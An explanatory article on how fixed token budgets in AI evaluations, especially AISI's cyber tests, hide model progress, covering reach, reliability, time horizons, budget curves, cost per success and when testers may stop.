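Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so more tokens mostly meant higher costs. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer. The invented figures below show how a fixed budget can hide this improvement.

| Token budget | Older model | Newer model | Difference (points) |
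|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 36% | 6 |
| 10 million | 34% | 52% | 18 |
| 50 million | 35% | 63% | 28 |

A tester who always allowed 1 million tokens would report modest progress between the two models, because most of the newer model's advantage is on tasks that can't be finished within that budget.

AISI found that harder tasks need more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed grew roughly in line with the time a human expert would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those tasks.

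The paper separates progress into reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, greater reliability on five and greater efficiency on four. Gains in efficiency raise scores more at small budgets, while gains in reach and reliability raise them more at large budgets. A fixed budget therefore understates progress when the newly solvable tasks are long enough to outweigh the gains in efficiency.

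Newer models clearly gained more from each increase in token budget on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

### How the budget changes the measured pace of progress

AISI also measures 80% time horizons, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models in July 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models from the previous year, the horizon's growth rate was about 60% higher at the larger budget, so the horizon doubled in a little under two thirds of the time.

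These estimates are less certain than the finding that larger budgets help. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took a human 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

AISI acknowledged that its token cap understates what models can do, but said one reason for keeping it was that a low limit leaves some tasks unsolved and lets testers compare models over time. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt under the cap. Keeping the same limit is reasonable for following a trend, but the results don't show the most a model can do, so a safety claim needs tests with a larger budget.

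### Reporting a curve instead of one score

AISI recommends reporting performance as a curve that shows the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. For tasks with a right or wrong result, the height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (attempts that had succeeded by t tokens) / (all attempts).

If three of ten attempts succeed, after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens, the success rate is 10% with a budget of 2 million tokens, 20% with 10 million and 30% with 50 million. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, it gives only a lower bound on the success rate with a larger budget.

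Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long attempts instead of running a separate test at each budget. However, METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, points out that a model that knows it has a small budget may choose a quicker approach, much as a person would plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. A curve drawn from long attempts may therefore understate how well the model would do under a tight budget.

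METR also considers a single score sufficient where a larger token budget hardly changes the result. HealthBench appears to be such a case, although a tester has to try a larger budget at least once to find out. Readers of published results often can't tell whether a larger budget would change the score much. AISI's researchers examined 61 sources that reported scores on these benchmarks, and 42 did not disclose a token budget.

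### Cost and realistic budgets

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts at cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,100 per model. Further gains quickly become more expensive, because each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens may therefore gain no more than going from 5 to 10 million did.

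Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small token budgets, where few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already failed. The figures below are invented.

| Token budget | Average cost of an attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
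|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | 2 | $50 |
| 10 million | $6 | 30 | $20 |
| 50 million | $20 | 40 | $50 |

AISI proposes setting the budget at the lowest point, here 10 million tokens, to avoid overspending. That suits a customer who wants cheap results, but it is too low for a safety claim, because ten more attempts succeed at the higher budget and a determined attacker may be willing to pay $50 for a success.

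Whether a budget of tens of millions of tokens is realistic depends on the size of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may spend more on computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task. AISI's 20-hour exercise had a cost cap of about $80 per attempt, while an expert paid $50 an hour would cost $1,000.

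Other parts of a test may be less realistic than its budget. AISI's longer cyber exercises use small simulated networks without active defences. Success there with 100 million tokens doesn't show that the same budget would be enough against a defended system.

### When a tester may stop

In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues for letting models use tokens until their performance levels off or, if cost matters, until they cost more than a person would. The cost limit suits an employer choosing between a model and a worker. It is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker may be unable to hire an expert at any price.

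Whether the score levels off is a better test for safety. AISI's researchers treat a curve as nearly flat if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget. They measure this over the final doubling of tokens, which is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on their logarithmic scale, so the score must rise by less than 0.3 points.

Small tests can't reliably show whether a model's success rate is still rising as its token budget grows. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without. One late success in 60 adds 1.7 percentage points, enough to change a curve from flat to rising. Seeing no late success is equally weak evidence that the model has reached its limit. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require a check that larger budgets no longer let a model solve more problems. It also hopes to predict results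 at large budgets from attempts with smaller ones.

A tester can also check why attempts ended to judge whether a larger budget would help. Without feedback, 34.5% of attempts on TerminalBench used up their tokens, so a larger budget might well have helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 1.9% did. In the other 98.1%, the software stopped the model because it kept submitting equivalent answers. More tokens would not have changed those attempts, though a different prompt or a hint that the answer was wrong might have.
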